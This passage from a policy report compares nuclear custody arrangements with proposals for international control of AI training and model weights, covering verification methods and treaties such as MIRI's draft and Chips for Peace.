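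Compute accounting would not find stolen weights. Running one copy of a model on six chips for 60 days uses 8,640 chip-hours, about 2% of the unexplained time in a single centre. The method suits rules about large training runs and large-scale use, and Baker and colleagues limit their study to those. They define large-scale use as thousands of chips working for several months.

Baker and colleagues identify six sources of evidence that could each catch violations of such rules:

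- security features built into the chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure properties such as power use, combined with reruns of declared work;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence agencies.

An inspector who can see everything a chip does can also steal the model, so for every technical method, the inspection equipment must reveal only whether the operator has obeyed the rules. The designers of the information barrier faced the same problem with plutonium. For reruns, Baker and colleagues propose small computing clusters that both sides help to guard. Each side would still have to trust that the other had not tampered with the hardware, and Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

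None of this technology is ready for use against a determined government. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of development. They were more optimistic about a secure processor that engineers could attach to existing chips to record the contents of the chips' memory, and thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years.

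Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they need no new equipment. They might also reveal a secret copy of the weights, which counting chips or computing time would not do. But one or two people may be enough to make and hide a copy, and Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

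## Which lessons from nuclear custody apply to AI models?

The lessons about bargaining apply best. A rival that can catch up will resist a plan that preserves someone else's lead, and whoever gives something up will want something in return. The lessons about storage apply less well, because an AI developer can keep a copy of whatever it deposits. Three detailed proposals published between 2024 and 2026 would regulate chips and training but leave existing models with their developers. No government appears to have proposed international custody of models.

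### Winning support for a radical plan

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have seemed naive in most years. Zaidi and Dafoe say the US government could take it seriously in 1946 because the bomb was extremely disruptive and the war had convinced many people that ordinary politics had failed. They expect that equally radical plans for other technologies could become official policy in similar circumstances.

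The history supports a modest version of this lesson. One government adopted the plan, after altering it, and the Soviet Union, whose consent mattered most, refused. AI has also caused no harm as visible as the bombing of Hiroshima, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a future technology may not do so before governments have to decide how to control it.

Some researchers want to revive the 1946 idea anyway. Hatz, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager argued in 2024 that new technologies may demand international control on that scale, though they concede that it would require states to give up much of their sovereignty and has no modern precedent. Their argument doesn't explain why a government would accept such control. They also describe a milder "NPT+", in which advanced AI would spread to a limited extent under shared norms of use, with arrangements for sharing the benefits.

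Hatz counts this widening of the options as one of three uses of the nuclear analogy, along with warning against approaches that failed and supplying concepts. For example, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang adapted nuclear deterrence in 2025 into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attacks on AI infrastructure would discourage any state from seeking dominance. The analogy is useful in these ways, but a nuclear institution can inspire a proposal for AI and still be a bad model for it.

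Zaidi and Dafoe also stress the value of sceptical supporters, by which they mean officials who care mainly about national power. General Groves told Congress in January 1946 that the only choices were an enforceable world agreement to outlaw atomic weapons or exclusive supremacy for the United States and its dependable allies. Secretary of State Byrnes had ignored such sceptics in late 1945, when he left powerful congressmen out of his first attempts at international control, and they undermined him.

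But winning sceptics' support can make a plan harder for the other side to accept. Truman chose Baruch partly to reassure conservatives, and Baruch added the clause on the veto, which gave Moscow its easiest objection. The support also did not last. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks. A plan for AI would need the support of security officials, and its designers should expect them to ask for terms that the other side will dislike.

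The lesson on secrecy is better supported. Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's view that secrecy can badly damage a government's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. In 1946 it misled American planners about the size of their own arsenal and the public about denaturing. It also failed to keep the bomb from the Soviet Union. Hatz cites a 2022 study by Toby Ord, who concludes from Soviet spying that rival AI teams would stay close behind a leader even if the leader's security were as tight as Los Alamos's.

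The lesson is awkward to apply to AI models because custody is pointless unless the custodian keeps the weights secret, yet other governments will want proof of which models it holds and how it is using them. But also concealing how many models exist, what they can do and who has access to them would repeat the mistakes of the 1940s.

### Preserving one country's lead

According to Hatz's summary of their 2025 study for the research organisation RAND, Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not consider an AI plan fair if it locks in one nation's advantage.

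The dispute over who should disarm first supports Boudreaux and colleagues, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a difficulty for their argument, because it let five states keep their weapons and almost every other country still joined. They answer that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. That explains the superpowers' support better than it explains why so many countries without weapons accepted the treaty. Many of those countries had little prospect of a bomb, and they were promised access to nuclear energy. An unequal agreement can therefore succeed with states that are far behind, but it is much less likely to succeed with one that expects to catch up soon, as the Soviet Union did in 1946 and as China, about seven months behind the United States in AI, may now.

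Some Americans would deny that an agreement is needed. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the key to AI safety is continued American leadership in innovation. This is close to the second of Groves's choices and has the same weakness, because a lead does not stop a rival from acquiring the technology. Groves usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in 1949.

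### What would happen to existing models?

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace to AI. The United States and its allies would regulate their own leading developers, share the benefits of safe AI with other members, and withhold chips and cloud computing from countries that refused to join. Developers would keep their existing models, but their governments would require them to protect the weights from theft. Members would set rules on whether and how anyone could deploy a dangerous model.

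An international body would write standards and check whether governments followed them, much as the IAEA does. O'Keefe thinks a body that regulates AI companies directly is not feasible for now, because states will guard their authority over their own industries. The nuclear record supports his view, since most governments accepted inspectors but almost none deposited material.

The fullest text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans at all mental tasks until it can be done safely, which might take decades. The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations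 it uses:

- Runs above 10²⁴ operations are banned. Some leading models of 2025 had used several times as many.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
- Runs below 10²² need no approval.
- Further training of a model that predates the treaty is banned above 10²³ operations.

The draft would let developers keep and use their existing models, but it would restrict the machines that run them. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre open to inspectors, though the chips could remain private property. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 existing models had passed the main limit by mid-2025, and they accept that nobody can stop people from using those with public weights.

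One clause comes close to requiring a deposit, because it would let an international technical body demand copies of new models trained between the two limits, including the finished version. Inspectors could test a model while the developer kept its own copy, but storing a second copy would also give thieves another place to steal it from.

The draft assumes that governments will stop before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by being run, and that assumption is becoming harder to defend. Scher and colleagues say that if governments stop later, the rules will have to cover use as well as training and will be more invasive. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, can already build complete cyberattacks by itself. That is well short of a catastrophe on the scale they fear, but controls on future training would leave some dangerous abilities like this one untouched.

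*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) starts from a similar cap on training, signed by China and NATO members, and asks when governments should raise it. This plan would also leave existing models where they are. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), likewise focuses on future development and proposes a global moratorium on dangerous AI development.

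Other proposals are closer to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Scher and colleagues cite the "Multinational AGI Consortium", proposed in 2023, as an example of a joint global project that would develop advanced AI so that countries need not race. They prefer a halt because nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe, and an international laboratory would not know either. They suggest that a globally monitored project might be one condition for ending the halt. Ho and colleagues also envisioned an international body that would hold the technology itself.

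### Four questions for the proposals

Most nuclear custody schemes succeeded or failed on a few practical terms, and the same questions expose the weak points of the AI proposals.

| | *Chips for Peace* | MIRI's draft treaty | Finke's agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the leading state give up, and when? | Some of its gains from AI; no timetable | Large training runs and much AI research, once the treaty takes effect | Training above the cap, once the agreement takes effect |
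| What do the others receive? | Access to models, computing capacity, technical help or cash | Restraint by rivals, security and supervised access to AI infrastructure | Mainly restraint by rivals |
| Who decides on release? | National governments, under common standards | The United States and China, each with a veto | A new organisation sets the conditions for raising the cap |
| Can the former holder get back what it gave up? | It gives up no models | It keeps its chips and models | It can resume training after four months' notice |

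MIRI's draft would make both leading countries stop training new models on the same day, so neither would have to disarm first. But it would let them keep using old models, so whoever had the best private models on that day would keep them, and the ban on research would make it hard for anyone else to catch up. Scher and colleagues say their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead". It would stop the lead from growing, but it might also preserve the existing lead. China could reasonably make the complaint that Boudreaux and colleagues describe, although a seven-month lead is much smaller than a monopoly on the bomb.

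They also offer a staged version that would begin with transparency and confidence-building and add restrictions later. This would be easier to start, but it would bring back the argument over who takes the first risk and give states more time to hide chips.

O'Keefe has thought most about what the other countries would receive. These benefits could include subsidised use of leading models and dedicated computing capacity, and the recipients would help decide what was offered. He also warns that a country could take the weights and chips, then leave the agreement and keep both.

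Giving members only the model's answers would avoid this, but the supplier could then cut off a country for any reason. Buyers of nuclear fuel had the same worry after the United States changed the terms of existing contracts in 1978. A supply assurance for AI would need a second supplier or a neutral operator with its own data centre. The neutral operation would have to be far larger than the IAEA's store of sixty cylinders.

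Companies would also want compensation. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government can take private property for public purposes if it pays for it. But paying for the chips would not cover what a company loses by being barred from training its next model, which is probably more than the chips are worth.

**Who decides on release.** Suppose an American company wants to adapt an existing model for use in hospitals, with a training run of 5 × 10²² operations. This would take about 14 hours on 1,000 H100 chips, at the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume. Under the draft treaty, the company must first show the technical body its training code and data, and it must use only methods on an approved list. The American and Chinese inspectors must then both agree, so each can block a run by a company from the other's country. The technical body could make an exception for medical uses,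 but either government could veto it.

This rule resolves the dispute that split the designers of International Plutonium Storage, because nothing is released if the two governments disagree. But it is also easy to abuse, since either government could block a harmless project to hold back a competitor. The IAEA fuel bank reduces this risk by leaving each decision to the Director General under published criteria, and an AI treaty could handle routine requests the same way.

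Deciding when to lift the restrictions altogether is harder. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and found none that stated what had to be achieved before it ended. A fixed expiry date would be simple, but developers might spend the last months preparing to race. A council of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might not accept its verdict, and companies would work to satisfy the letter of any test rather than its purpose. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions. Governments may sign more readily if they can postpone that argument until afterwards, but they would know less about what they were agreeing to.

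**No host would have to promise to return a country's models**, because none of these proposals would send them abroad. That avoids the problem Iran's uranium raised in 2026, but it leaves everything within reach of the state that might break the agreement. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would reach it in about three hours and could finish a run a hundred times larger in 12 days, which is close to the IAEA's estimate of 7 to 10 days for turning plutonium metal into weapon parts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that other countries would have little time to react, but hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

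Finke's four months' notice would give other countries more time, but only if the departing state waited for the notice period to end. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built leading data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips for a large training run, members could leave in time to stay ahead of it. The clause therefore protects members better from outsiders than from each other.

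Finke also mentions a design in which governments hold digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. Soldiers who seized a data centre would then have chips that did not work. This would be stronger than any arrangement for plutonium, which its owner can use once the guards are gone. But governments could not yet rely on the technology, and each would be giving its main rival the power to shut down part of its economy. Finke assumes that an agreement would have to work without it.

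### Does the analogy mislead?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work as an export cartel, whose members need something that nobody else can get without them. Uranium and plutonium qualify, but the article contends that AI has no equivalent, since smugglers have moved large numbers of advanced chips to China and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. It recommends building on existing standards bodies, such as those for aviation and telecommunications.

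In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) argues that which lessons apply depends on the AI. Nuclear-style governance may suit systems that pose serious risks, need substantial resources to acquire and use, and rely on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, Vermeer looks to the rules on genetic engineering. A leading model can become easy to obtain within months, once somebody publishes an equally capable one that people can run cheaply. The nuclear comparison is therefore strongest for models that nobody has trained yet, which is why so many proposals focus on training.

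**Private developers.** Companies are building AI, whereas governments built the first atomic bombs. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reports that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University tracked for 2022, and sees economic and political power moving from governments to companies. This makes an agreement harder to enforce, but not impossible. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its companies obey the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Euratom has long regulated private nuclear operators directly. The more serious problem is that governments may not want to enforce an agreement strictly. O'Keefe warns that they may be lenient with their national champions, and that they would find it even harder to accept limits on AI they were building for themselves.

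AI researchers do not agree on how dangerous AI could be. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents gave a lower figure. Finke simply assumes that the signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Agreement on the danger would help but would not be enough, because in 1946 nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do and the talks still failed.

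Even one crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI Frontiers points out that the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Zaidi and Dafoe write that more nuclear weapons bring little further advantage once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, and they see no such plateau for AI. This difference affects what owners can give up. Russia could sell 500 tonnes of weapons uranium because it had more than it needed, but an AI developer's surplus consists of old models that its competitors have already matched, and putting those in custody would protect nobody. To be useful, custody would have to cover the models that their owners most want to use.

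The IAEA's Statute took effect more than three years after Eisenhower proposed the agency. Limits on AI training could become outdated in that time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a training run of 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²². Their proposed treaty would let the head of its technical body tighten the limits immediately, and the change could last up to 30 days before the United States and China had to approve it. The treaty would also ban research that makes training more efficient.

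The first answer improves on the nuclear treaties, but the second is more doubtful. The 1946 plan also took dangerous research away from nations, but it gave that research to the Authority, so the Authority's staff would have kept up with the science. MIRI's technical body would learn mainly from watching the medium-sized training runs that the treaty still allowed. It would have to recognise forbidden discoveries by any of the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to make them.

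### What have governments proposed?

The proposals for international control described here come from researchers. No government is known to have offered to place its country's models with an international custodian or asked another to do so, though governments may privately discuss ideas they would not publish. When governments, including those of the United States and China, talked about AI in late 2026, they discussed human oversight and how to handle incidents, and they could agree on both without giving up any of their models.

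Both leading countries also have strong reasons to hold on to their models. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* quotes President Xi Jinping's call to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, and a 2025 Chinese government framework that calls the technology "a new focus of international competition". In 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt.

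The talks on incidents could still become the first stage of the gradual route that Scher and colleagues suggest, which starts with transparency. The later stages might not follow, though, since almost thirty years of declarations under the 1997 plutonium guidelines have not led to international custody.
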